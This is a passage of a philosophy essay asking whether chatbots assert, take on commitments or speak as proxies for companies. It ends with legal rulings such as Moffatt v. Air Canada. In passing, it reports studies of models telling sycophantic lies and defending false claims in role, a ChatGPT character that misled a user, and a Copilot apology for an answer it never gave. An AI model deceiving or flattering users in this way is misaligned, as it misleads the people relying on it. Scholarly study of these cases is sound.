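This reply is weaker when the chatbot marks the change from fiction to fact without being told to. Suppose it finishes the story and adds, "In reality, the last train from your station leaves at 22:15." It has distinguished the time it made up from the time it looked up, and by Searle's test only the time it looked up can be a mistake. Tolstoy did something similar when he put a serious remark in a novel.

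Marking the change doesn't prove that the chatbot has an intention, because a model could have learned that such notes often follow stories. Evidence from inside the model would be better, and a little exists. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a labelled story changed what Gemma represented as factual much less than a conversation did. The difference between fiction and fact therefore seems to affect the model's internal states as well as the user's reaction. A follower of Searle can still deny that these states amount to intentions, but would need an argument about what intentions are, since the output is no longer like marks in the sand.

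Chatbots don't always keep stories and facts apart. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines conversations between a user named Brooks and a ChatGPT character called Lawrence. The character drew on familiar science fiction plots, and Brooks believed what it told him. When Brooks eventually confronted it, Lawrence agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated". The conventions of fiction protect readers only if they know the conventions apply, and Brooks didn't. His belief doesn't show that the chatbot never distinguished fiction from fact, since people are also taken in by human hoaxers, who know the difference. His mistake was also easy to make, because chatbots usually do separate stories from facts, and users learn to expect it.

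## Assertion as commitment, and whether a chatbot can be held to one

A station clerk who tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40 has to answer for the claim, but a novelist who writes the same sentence doesn't. Some philosophers define assertion as taking on this kind of commitment, often without requiring the speaker to believe what they say. Without that requirement, a machine that has no beliefs might still make assertions, provided that it can be committed to something.

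### Liability to blame and a duty to defend

Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract or taking a binding oath. He wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an assertion makes the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" if the proposition is false, unless the speaker has a good enough excuse. The American philosopher William Alston wrote in 2000 that an asserter knowingly exposes herself to blame if what she says is false.

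These penalties are mostly informal. A traveller who misses her train because of what the clerk said may complain, and she and her friends may stop trusting the clerk. Marsili (2024) points out in *The definition of assertion* that the liability concerns what other people are permitted to do, whether or not they do it. A clerk whom nobody criticises is still liable, just as a driver who parks illegally is liable to a fine even if no warden comes by.

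The American philosopher Robert Brandom emphasises the consequences of asserting something. On his account, the speaker takes on a duty to defend the assertion against legitimate challenges, and allows hearers to assert it themselves, along with anything that follows from it. So the traveller can tell a friend that there is time for dinner, and if the friend doubts it, she can refer him to the clerk, who then has to give a reason. John MacFarlane adds that a speaker can meet a challenge by deferring to someone else, as the clerk does by pointing to the printed timetable, and can escape the duty only by withdrawing the statement.

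Marsili calls liability to blame "accountability" and the duty to defend "discursive responsibility", and argues that asserting involves both, because either can occur without the other. Suppose a man at a dinner for colleagues says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, though he knows that he never invited one of them and asked the other to stay late at the office. He presented this as a guess, so he doesn't have to show that it is true, but his colleagues can still blame him for suggesting it. Conversely, a speaker in a debating competition who has agreed to argue for an absurd thesis must answer objections to it, but nobody can blame her for its being false.

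Guesses and assertions also differ in which questions hearers may fairly ask about them. A hearer may ask "What makes you think that?" about either. "Is that true?" is a fair response to an assertion, but someone who has only guessed can dismiss it by saying that she doesn't know. If chatbots take on commitments at all, one that prints "I'd guess around 23:40" takes on less than one that prints the time without qualification.

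In *Assertoric Commitments*, Kissine (2008) reads Brandom as holding that people never assert anything without a justification, and objects that they sometimes do. For example, someone may call John a liar and add that she can't say why but would bet her life on it. Brandom answers that such cases make sense only as exceptions in a practice where speakers can usually back up their claims. Kissine replies that this doesn't explain why a sarcastic remark about the lovely weather, made during a downpour, isn't one of the exceptions. Requiring the speaker's grounds to guarantee the truth of what is said would exclude sarcasm, but it would also exclude lies and honest mistakes.

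The objection works against the view that an asserter must have a justification, but less well against the view that an asserter must owe one. The lying clerk can owe the traveller an explanation he can't give, much as people can owe money they don't have.

### Presenting a proposition as true

The philosopher Peter Pagin thinks someone can take on all these responsibilities without asserting anything. In Marsili's version of his test, a speaker says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." She has agreed to accept blame if Socrates did exist and to answer challenges on the matter. But she doesn't seem to have claimed that he never existed, and what she said could be accurate even if he did.

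Marsili responds by adding a condition. On the resulting definition, a speaker asserts a proposition when three things hold:

1. The speaker utters an expression that has the proposition as its content.
2. The speaker thereby presents the proposition as true.
3. The speaker thereby becomes both accountable and discursively responsible for it.

An act presents a proposition as true, in this sense, if the act is correct only when the world is as the proposition describes it. We would call the clerk's statement wrong if the train left at 22:15, but we wouldn't call Pagin's sentence wrong just because Socrates existed. Guesses can also be wrong in this way, so we need the third condition to separate them from assertions.

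Searle also treats assertion as a commitment. Under his essential condition, an assertion counts as an undertaking about how things are. He described both parts of the commitment in a 2010 book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that a speaker is expected to be able to give reasons for a statement and "can be held publicly responsible if it turns out to be false". Unlike Marsili, he also makes expressing a belief part of asserting. Someone who keeps Searle's essential condition but drops his sincerity condition has a commitment account and no longer needs to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs to express.

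A chatbot's answer about the train could meet the first two of Marsili's conditions fairly easily. If Stone and Stojnić are right about meaning, the sentence has the proposition as its content, and users call the answer wrong when the time is wrong. The third condition may reintroduce mental states. Alston required the speaker to take on liability knowingly, and Peirce thought that an asserter also gives evidence of a belief and tries to convince the hearer. Marsili leaves open whether the commitment must be intentional, noting that some theorists allow unintentional assertions and that a clause can exclude them if necessary. For people, this question concerns slips of the tongue and phrases repeated in an unfamiliar language, but its answer determines whether a machine without intentions can make assertions at all.

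### Norms for making an assertion

Commitments follow from an assertion. Many philosophers have looked instead for a rule about when a speaker may make one, and three of their proposals bear on machines:

- The knowledge norm: assert only what you know.
- The justification norm: assert only what you have good enough reason to believe.
- The belief norm: assert only what you believe.

Timothy Williamson, who defended the knowledge norm in 1996, held that such a norm defines assertion. An utterance that breaks the norm is still an assertion if the speaker is subject to it. The table applies the three norms to some familiar speakers.

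| Speaker | Knowledge norm | Justification norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk whose timetable went out of date that morning | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| A clerk who guesses and believes the guess | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Stella, who teaches evolution without believing it | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| A chatbot with a current timetable and no beliefs, if the norms apply to it | Disputed | Kept, if it can have reasons | Broken |

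The entry under the knowledge norm is disputed because Bernard Williams thought that a machine could know a departure time without believing it.

Researchers have tested which norm of assertion people follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2013 study in which John Turri told participants about Maria, a watch collector whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex. Asked whether Maria should tell a guest that she has one, most said no, which suggests that an assertion has to be true to be proper. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel later pointed out that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken. When they removed that detail and asked whether her statement was permissible, most participants gave answers that fit the justification norm. Markus Kneer got similar results in several countries, and also found that people don't consider a hunch a good enough basis for an assertion.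 Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced much of the disagreement to the word "should", which participants can take as a question about what would serve Maria's purposes. If she wants to give her guest accurate information, she shouldn't say that she has the Rolex.

The evidence now favours the justification norm, though not conclusively. If that norm is right, a speaker can properly assert something without believing it. But the participants in these studies were judging human speakers, and the studies assumed that the norm applied to those speakers.

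Zheng and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit in their work on Moorean sentences. They write each norm as a table A(s, u), which has the value 1 if a speaker in situation s may say u, and 0 otherwise. A norm can permit a false statement. Under the belief norm, for instance, Robin may say that the glass skywalk is unsafe if she believes it is, even though it is safe. Reading aloud has a different table, under which the reader must say what is on the page, whatever her beliefs or evidence. We have to know which table governs an utterance before we can judge it, and we can't use the tables themselves to determine which one governs a chatbot's utterances.

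### What it takes for a norm to apply

*The Polite Liar* calls models' unjustified statements a "structural discourtesy to truth" without first showing that the norms of assertion apply to models. The criticism is fair only if they do, because a novelist also writes sentences without evidence and doesn't violate those norms.

One proposal is that a norm applies to speakers who understand it. Williams and Bayne think chatbots may meet this condition to some extent. They find it plausible that the models implicitly encode the norms of assertion, because chatbots' behaviour largely fits those norms. Some theorists require only implicit understanding, even from people. But a system can fit a rule without being subject to it. An automatic train that always stops at red signals fits the rule for drivers, but nobody would discipline the train if it failed to stop.

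Another proposal is that speakers must intentionally accept the norm. This would turn the question about norms into the earlier question of whether chatbots have intentions. It also seems too strict, because a clerk who privately rejects the practice of telling passengers the truth can still be criticized for lying to them.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a position in a normative practice is a standing that people confer, and it rejects the search for a qualifying capacity. People confer this standing through scorekeeping, Brandom's term for how participants in a conversation keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to say. On this view, examining a chatbot's internal states can't show whether it has the standing, just as examining a banknote's paper can't show whether it is legal tender.

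This is partly right, since commitments exist only where people recognise them. But people can treat something as answerable when it is incapable of being so. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but putting the pigs on trial did not make them answerable for what they had done. Similarly, if users began to blame chatbots for false train times, we could still ask whether the blame made sense.

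### Butlin and Viebahn's argument

Butlin and Viebahn offer a test of when it would make sense. They treat assertion as a social practice governed by norms, and hold that only something that others can sanction is able to take part. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anything capable of asserting must produce outputs whose function is to describe.
2. It must also be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with.
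3. Language models with only pretraining fail the first requirement.
4. Models that developers have further trained for correctness, or for staying close to their sources, may meet the first requirement but fail the second.
5. So neither kind of model is capable of asserting.

The first requirement concerns what an output is for, which can differ from what it does. Pretraining adjusts a model to continue text in a likely way, so its outputs may have no function beyond being statistically probable. Suppose most of the pages in its training text give an old time for the last train. A pretrained model that prints the old time isn't malfunctioning, because it is doing what it was trained to do. If developers then reward true answers and penalise false ones, the same output becomes a failure to do what the system is for. Williams and Bayne accept this reasoning, and add that chatbots continue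 to exist partly because their outputs are useful as information.

The kind of further training a model has had therefore matters. Training on human ratings may give a model's outputs the function of pleasing the user as well as describing the world, and these functions can conflict.

A descriptive function isn't enough for assertion, because printed timetables and thermometers have one too. The second requirement, being open to sanction, is supposed to exclude them. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, this requirement has three parts.

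The people who deal with the speaker must keep track of its credibility. Chatbots meet this condition, because users can and do notice how often a given chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself.

The speaker must also be sensitive to the fact that hearers are keeping track. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots might meet this condition too, because training on human feedback shapes a model according to people's assessments of its credibility. This seems generous, since the raters assessed the model before the traveller asked about her train, and her own opinion of the chatbot may never reach it. If the company does use her complaint, it will probably use it to train a later model, which is not quite the system that misled her. When a clerk gives the wrong time, the same clerk can learn from the complaint.

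Finally, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn hold that even advanced chatbots fail this requirement. To show why it is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people can press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy, and it responds to their feedback, but it seems absurd to say that they are punishing it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that this is because nothing is at stake for the thermometer.

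They don't give a theory of what it is to have something at stake. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or else care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. The second condition is less demanding and harder to rule out. A chatbot that works for hours to book a journey, and tries other routes when one fails, acts somewhat as if it cared whether the traveller arrives. Even if this counts as caring, it is not yet an interest in being believed. For that, the chatbot would need to treat losing the traveller's trust as a setback to something it cares about.

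### Whether an asserter needs something to lose

An asserter's interests matter to us partly for a practical reason. Marsili notes that the risk of damaging their reputation gives speakers a motive not to say false things, which helps keep assertion useful as a source of information. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* takes a related view, that anyone who asserts something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it.

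If the purpose of sanctions is to keep statements reliable, developers may be able to do that without sanctions. They can train a model to give fewer false answers whether or not the training is bad for the model, just as recalibrating a thermometer makes it more accurate. People who rely on the model's answers would be no worse informed. The need for reliability therefore explains why human asserters must have something to lose, but it doesn't show that every asserter must.

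Butlin and Viebahn have a better reason, which is that sanctioning someone differs from adjusting them. When the traveller reproaches the clerk, she treats him as having let her down. If the reproach couldn't matter to him at all, it would be hard to distinguish from pressing a button. The thermometer example supports this idea, but possibly for the wrong reason. Williams and Bayne observe that the thermometer also can't explain or defend its readings, switch between stating and storytelling, or understand what it displays. They think that if we imagine it with all these abilities, it becomes less obvious that it couldn't assert even to a limited degree.

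Human speakers with nothing to lose are also a difficulty for the requirement. A clerk on his last shift before emigrating, who will never see the traveller again and doesn't care what she thinks, still asserts that the last train leaves at 23:40. The natural reply is that he has interests in general and that people could sanction him in other circumstances. That is probably enough to save the requirement, since it concerns the capacity to assert rather than each assertion. But a particular assertion can still carry no real risk for the speaker, so risk and assertion are less closely connected than the thermometer example suggests.

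On Marsili's account, a speaker is accountable when other people may criticise it for a false claim, even if the criticism does not hurt it. Someone who adopts that account could accept that chatbots have no interests and still argue that they make assertions. That person would have to explain why it is appropriate to criticise a chatbot, and not just to point out that it is wrong, as people do with clocks.

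### Toddlers and partial assertion

Butlin and Viebahn find that chatbots meet two parts of the test and fail the third, and conclude that chatbots can't assert. In the journal *Inquiry*, Williams and Bayne take these mixed results as a reason to change the question. They think the results fit better with the view that chatbots have part of what an asserter has.

They compare learning to assert with learning to walk. A child who manages a few unsteady steps is neither simply a walker nor a non-walker. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is at a similar stage with assertion. She may reliably say "dino!" when she sees a picture of a dinosaur but have only a confused idea of what a dinosaur is. Experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello suggest that young children have a rudimentary grasp of the norms for making claims.

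Sanctions apply to a toddler only partly. Adults loosely track a child's credibility, believing her more as she grows older and more reliable. A toddler doesn't worry about her reputation, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. But she can learn from correction, as when an adult tells her that the animal she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are in a similar position, because people assess them against the norms of assertion and some of them respond appropriately to correction.

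The comparison doesn't imply that chatbots are like toddlers in every respect. Williams and Bayne think chatbots come much closer than toddlers to an adult's grasp of the norms, and may understand many words better. They take no position on which is nearer to full assertion overall, though they find it plausible that toddlers are.

Green and Michel objected that asserting, like promising, appointing and betting, doesn't come in degrees. A defender of this view can accept that children are hard to classify. The defender would say that each child becomes able to assert at a definite point, but that we can't tell when she reaches it.

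The objection is convincing for some of these acts. A bet is either on or off, because somebody has to pay. Appointments are similar, since people can't be sure of their duties if one of them has only partly become treasurer. The consequences of assertion, however, seem to come in degrees. We blame a ten-year-old for a false statement more than we blame a four-year-old and less than we blame an adult, and we expect each to defend a claim to a different extent. If asserting means taking on these responsibilities, as commitment theorists hold, it would be surprising for the ability to develop all at once.

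Green and Michel could still hold that the ability develops gradually while each utterance either is an assertion or isn't. A child learns chess over months, but each move is either legal or illegal. Williams and Bayne could accept this compromise without giving up much, because their main conclusion is about the capacity for assertion. But it doesn't answer the traveller's question, which is about a single sentence.

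Comparing chatbots to toddlers can also hide a difference between them. Parents treat "zoo!" as a claim partly to help the child become someone who makes claims. They expect her to become answerable later, and in the meantime they check what she says with the nursery. Nobody knows whether more training will make chatbots answerable in the same way, since it might improve their accuracy and explanations without giving them anything to lose. Williams and Bayne accept that how we classify current chatbots depends on empirical findings that could change. They are more confident that some machines between answering machines and the most sophisticated machines of the distant future will partly assert.

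### Defending and taking back an answer

Much of the case for partial assertion rests on what chatbots do when someone questions them. Williams and Bayne say we expect people who assert a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, avoid flatly contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. They say advanced chatbots do all four to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

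How much a model defends a statement depends heavily on its training. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents defends its false statements much as a misinformed person would, in good faith. This behavior is harder to excuse in the models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to play characters. Deeper training made those models stand by false statements far more often without giving them any better evidence, so their persistence seems to be part of the role they play.

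Models also yield to users when they shouldn't, as in the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied. Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, but a speaker obliged to defend a claim shouldn't drop it merely because a hearer would like a different answer.

A high rate of retraction therefore shows little by itself. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 train times, of which 20 are wrong, and a user objects to every one. If it takes back 16 of the wrong times and 8 of the right ones, two thirds of its retractions correct a real error. If it takes back 16 of the wrong times and 64 of the right ones, only a fifth do, the same as the share of wrong times among the original 100. The chatbot corrects 16 errors in both cases, but in the second its retractions don't help the user tell which times were wrong.

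Chatbots can be just as undiscriminating when they apologise. *Chatbot apologies: beyond bullshit* describes a user who began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it gave the other day had cost them $130. Copilot apologised, although the conversation contained no earlier answer. A human clerk would want to know what the answer had been before apologising for it.

Better evidence comes from the MASK study, where GPT-4o's admissions of lying usually matched what it had done. But the model could have made accurate admissions without believing it had done anything wrong.

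Even perfect responses to challenges wouldn't amount to a commitment on a chatbot's part. Gary Watson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes an asserter's primary commitment, to the claim's being defensible, from a secondary commitment to respond if someone queries it or things go wrong. The secondary commitment follows from the primary one. A clerk who walks away when the traveller objects still owed her a response. Training can make a chatbot respond as a committed speaker would, whether or not it owes anyone a response. Good responses are evidence that a system could carry out a commitment, which is part of being fit to have one.

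*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the entitlements and commitments that speech creates are always directed at particular speakers. The clerk owes an answer to the traveller he spoke to, and still owes it the next morning. With a chatbot, it is hard to say what would owe her an answer. The model takes part in a vast number of conversations and may keep no record of hers, and the conversation in which it gave her the time is over. If she complains in a new one, the chatbot will probably apologise and may find her the right train, but it would do the same for someone who had invented the complaint.

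For now, when a chatbot defends or retracts a statement, this only resembles commitment. The resemblance is still useful because a traveller who asks "Are you sure?" may get a reason she can check, such as a link to the timetable. But she can't hold the chatbot responsible if she misses the train, and she will have to ask the railway or the company that runs the chatbot to reimburse her taxi fare.

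## Whether the assertion belongs to the company or person behind the machine

A traveller who sends the railway her taxi bill treats the chatbot's answer as something the railway told her. If she is right, the chatbot's own beliefs and intentions may not matter, because the railway makes the assertion and the chatbot only delivers it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which a principal asserts something through a proxy, who produces the words.

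### A spokesperson, a script and a child sent shopping

In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping Trump's phones. Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, replied that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen, and a reporter wrote that Obama had asserted this through Lewis. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains how this is possible by comparing spokespeople to money. A $20 bill buys things only because people accept it as money. Similarly, Lewis's words commit Obama only because Obama authorised him to speak and the audience understands the practice and knows that Lewis has the job. Under those conditions, Obama is committed much as if he had said the words himself, even if he was asleep when Lewis spoke.

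The sincerity condition then applies differently to the two men. Obama has to believe that nobody ordered surveillance, while Lewis only has to believe that Obama wants to assert this through him. Ludwig also mentions a spokesman for Richard Nixon who denied on Nixon's behalf that a certain decision had ever come before the president. The spokesman may well have thought this false, but Ludwig holds that any lie was Nixon's. That seems right, though it doesn't clear the spokesman of all blame. Garcia-Godinez considers what principals and proxies each contribute to what they do together, which leaves room to blame a spokesman for knowingly helping.

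Reading out someone else's script can require even less of the speaker. Suppose a station manager writes a notice about the last train and asks a visitor who knows no English to read it aloud phonetically. Whether the statement is sincere depends on whether the manager believes it, and the visitor needs no belief about trains or even about what the words mean. Ludwig's spokespeople do more, because they use the words with a meaning of their own. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", for example, he would have been talking about himself.

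Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, describes a case in which the speaker has more freedom. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. If someone later asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer. Lisa will mostly be making requests, and Searle's sincerity condition for a request is a desire. Bart wants flour but has no desire for the particular brand she picks, so he supplies the general attitude while leaving the particulars to her. But if Lisa tells the shopkeeper that her father is baking for a wedding, and he isn't, Bart hasn't lied, because he only sent her to buy flour.

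### From people to machines

Years before ChatGPT, Nickel wrote about programs that turn data into sentences, such as route planners. Google Maps could produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had ever considered, so Nickel credits the program with their content. But Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it states, and traces the force of the directions back to whoever is responsible for the program. That may be a person, a company or nobody at all.

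This division suggests an answer to Bernard Williams, who argued that a machine with a direct route from its internal states to its print-out cannot be insincere. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer paying engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. The false directions are intended rather than a malfunction, and Nickel calls this a kind of insincerity. It is easiest to understand as the insincerity of the people who arranged it, since they are the ones who believe another route is faster.

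In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) imagine two systems that enforce speed limits in a German district. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and posts letters, such as one fining a driver €50 for doing 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Green and Michel accept that the letter conveys information, as a frog's bright skin signals that the frog is toxic. But they doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it doesn't represent to itself what it is trying to bring about. The second system, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers to explain themselves and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel argue that the best explanation of this behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to RobotCop, and that it would then perform speech acts on behalf of the police department.

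RobotCop wouldn't need the complicated intentions about a hearer that Grice described, because the department's existing commitments would partly take their place. Green and Michel explain this with taxes. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000 before any official opens the file. A tax collector who writes to that person puts into words a demand the state was already committed to making.

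Williams and Bayne say the police department has adopted an attitude of "blanket endorsement" towards the system's outputs. Green and Michel's condition is narrower, requiring the outputs to fall within the department's commitments. Read strictly, it would mean that a false accusation is not the department's assertion, because a department that enforces the speed limit is not committed in advance to telling an innocent driver that she was speeding. Yet false accusations are the ones for which drivers most need someone to answer. Green and Michel can't intend this result, because they also imagine RobotCops designed to lie about a driver's speed. The commitment must therefore cover a kind of statement, such as reports of measured speeds, whether or not each one is true. They claim only that machines like RobotCop are technologically possible.

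Arora (2024) is more generous and, according to Williams and Bayne, counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. This makes some sense, because a railway that hangs a talking clock in its station is telling passengers the time, and they can fairly complain to the railway if the clock is slow. But if so simple a device can be a proxy, we learn almost nothing about a device from its being one. Its status depends on someone taking responsibility for its output, and if the railway closes the station and leaves the clock running, it is hard to say who is still telling anyone the time.

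### Whether a general chatbot has a principal

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, describes Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about Covid-19. When asked about vaccinations, Helen could reply that health services had given 2,414,347,324 doses as of 21 June 2021, a figure it drew from World Health Organization data. No human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it. By contrast, when a phone reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, the brother chose both the words and the recipient. A station announcement such as "The train from Union station will enter platform 4 in 3 minutes" can be of either kind, because a railway can record the whole sentence or have an algorithm assemble it from separate data.

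Williams and Bayne argue against proxy accounts because nobody, in their view, is a clear candidate for the principal in a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

A defender of such accounts might not object to the conclusion, but might say that the absence of a human thought behind the sentence doesn't establish it.

A spokesperson who answers a reporter's unexpected question with "That's not what he said" also says a sentence the principal never thought of, and Ludwig still treats the spokesperson as representing the principal. Helen has a fairly clear principal too, since the people who ran it set it up to report official figures and could answer for those figures.

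General-purpose chatbots also lack the authority to speak for their developers. Suppose the chatbot on a railway's website gives one traveller 23:40 as the time of the last train and gives another 22:15. The railway has contradicted itself, and either traveller can complain. If a general-purpose chatbot gives the same two answers, its developer hasn't contradicted itself, because it never took a position on the train. Such chatbots will also produce arguments for either side of a debate on request, so a developer that asserted everything its chatbot printed would contradict itself constantly. Ludwig's requirement about the audience isn't met either, since people who repeat something from ChatGPT don't usually think they are repeating a statement by OpenAI.

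A developer may still make a more general claim, for example by advertising its chatbot as a reliable source of information. But that does not mean the developer asserts each statement the chatbot produces, just as a company that sells an accurate thermometer does not tell its customers that it is 19°C today.

Sometimes the user is the principal. Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that current systems assert, accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions. If a clerk asks a chatbot to draft an email about tomorrow's trains, reads the draft and sends it, the clerk has asserted what it states, just as a politician asserts what is in a ghostwritten speech by delivering it. It is less clear whether the clerk asserts anything when the software sends replies the clerk hasn't read. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn in *The Testimony Gap* that using AI could lead to people being held responsible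 for claims they never asserted. This is hard to avoid in cases like the clerk's, because correspondents have good reason to think that a message from the clerk's address is the clerk's own.

Sparrow and Flenady also hold that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, because a source with a long record of being right gives people some reason to believe it even if nobody accepts responsibility for it. It is more convincing as a claim about complaints, which need someone to receive them.

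### Conduits and spokespeople with latitude

Butlin and Viebahn's objection, as Williams and Bayne report it, applies even where there is an obvious principal. Someone who reads from another person's script is only a conduit and doesn't assert anything. A spokesperson with more freedom asserts that the principal holds a certain view, and can be sanctioned for misrepresenting it. If chatbots are conduits, proxy accounts don't support the idea that chatbots themselves assert. If they are like spokespeople with more freedom, they need the understanding, beliefs and intentions that critics say they lack.

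The objection works well against anyone who argues that chatbots make assertions because they are proxies. Nickel's example doesn't support that argument, because an eight-year-old can already make assertions of her own. Ludwig's account doesn't support it either, because Ludwig holds that a spokesperson must act intentionally to fill the role and that the spokesperson's intentions help fix what the words mean. A machine without intentions could not be a spokesperson in this sense, whatever its principal wanted.

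But a defender of proxy assertion can accept that the chatbot asserts nothing and still hold that the railway asserts something. For example, a departure board might calculate delays and display "Expected 23:52". Nobody wrote that time down beforehand, and the board has no view about what the railway believes. But the railway decided what the board would report and how it would work out the times, and it stands by the results. A machine can therefore produce the content of a company's assertion, much as Nickel proposed, without having any of the disputed capacities.

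Williams and Bayne would probably reply that this treats an advanced chatbot as just an elaborate departure board, and so ignores what made machine assertion seem plausible. They are right that it leaves out the chatbot's own abilities. An account of what chatbots can do would have to include those abilities, but an account of what the railway has told its passengers doesn't need to.

The comparison with the board has a different weakness. A board can display only times, platforms and a few standard messages, so the railway knows roughly what it is committing itself to. A chatbot on the railway's website might also recommend a restaurant or comment on a passenger's divorce. The railway plausibly stands behind the train times, for the same reason that Bart stands behind the flour, but not behind the remarks about the divorce. Statements such as "You can claim a taxi fare if you miss your connection"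 fall in between, because they concern the railway's business but the railway may never have approved them.

### Sentences that nobody at the company has read

If the railway asserts what its chatbot prints, Searle's sincerity condition should apply to the railway. But can a company believe something that none of its staff has considered? Ludwig discusses a related puzzle about a chess club that will meet at the library on Friday nights if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. Its members decide each point by a separate majority vote.

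| | First third of members | Second third | Last third | Club's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The location is central | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The time is convenient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The facilities are adequate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three are true | No | No | No | Yes |

The club then announces that the library meets all its requirements, though no member believes this. Ludwig still counts the announcement as sincere. Ludwig holds that a group is not an agent with a mind of its own, and that calling it sincere means only that its members are jointly committed to acting in line with what it announces. Talk of the group's "belief" is shorthand for that joint commitment.

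The example shows that a group can sincerely assert something without any member believing it. It doesn't quite show that a group can assert something no member has thought of, because the club's members at least voted on the three points. Green and Michel's tax example does show this, since the state is committed to demanding $3,000 before anyone has calculated the amount. A railway can likewise be committed to "Expected 23:52" by deciding in general to stand by what the board displays.

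On this account, a company's sincerity depends on what it is prepared to do. When the railway's chatbot tells a traveller that she can claim for a taxi, the statement is sincere if the railway is committed to paying such claims, even if nobody there has seen the conversation. If the railway has never paid for taxis and does not intend to, the statement is insincere by Ludwig's test, which is an odd use of the word because no person has tried to deceive her. The railway might prefer to say that the chatbot exceeded its authority and that the railway asserted nothing. That would be more persuasive if passengers could tell which answers the chatbot was authorised to give.

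### Three rulings on chatbot statements

Nickel imagined a company whose ticket-selling system overlooks a recent rise in air fares, and which then disowns the agreements because they didn't reflect its intentions. Eleven years later, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after the death of a grandmother when the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline did not allow this. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot had linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted its advice.

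Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, since the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

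A Georgia state court ruled for ChatGPT's developer in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false answer that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. The court held that the journalist had not believed the output and that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings about its limits. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Neither ground required the court to decide whether OpenAI had said anything about Walters.

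Later in 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court treated the post as a factual claim that xAI had adopted as its own. This ruling comes closer to proxy assertion than the Canadian one does, partly because Grok posts in public from an account under its own name, whereas ChatGPT had answered one journalist in a private conversation.

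### Liability without assertion

None of these rulings settles who, if anyone, asserted the chatbot's sentences. People are often legally responsible for things they didn't do. Bart may have to pay for a jar that Lisa broke in the shop, for example. So *Moffatt* doesn't show that the sentence about bereavement fares was Air Canada's assertion. People also assert things without becoming liable, as when someone tells a friend a harmless lie, so *Walters* doesn't show that ChatGPT's sentence was nobody's assertion.

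The tribunal found Air Canada liable for both a lack of care and a misrepresentation, but only the misrepresentation bears on assertion. The airline was careless in how it maintained its software, and it could have been just as careless about a loose step on an aircraft, which would involve no assertion. Misrepresentation also requires that someone represented something to the customer, and the tribunal attributed the chatbot's statement to the airline. A philosopher could take this as evidence that proxy assertion through machines is already an ordinary practice. Ludwig's account gives this some support, because it holds that the community's acceptance of an arrangement makes one party's words commit another, and courts are part of the community.

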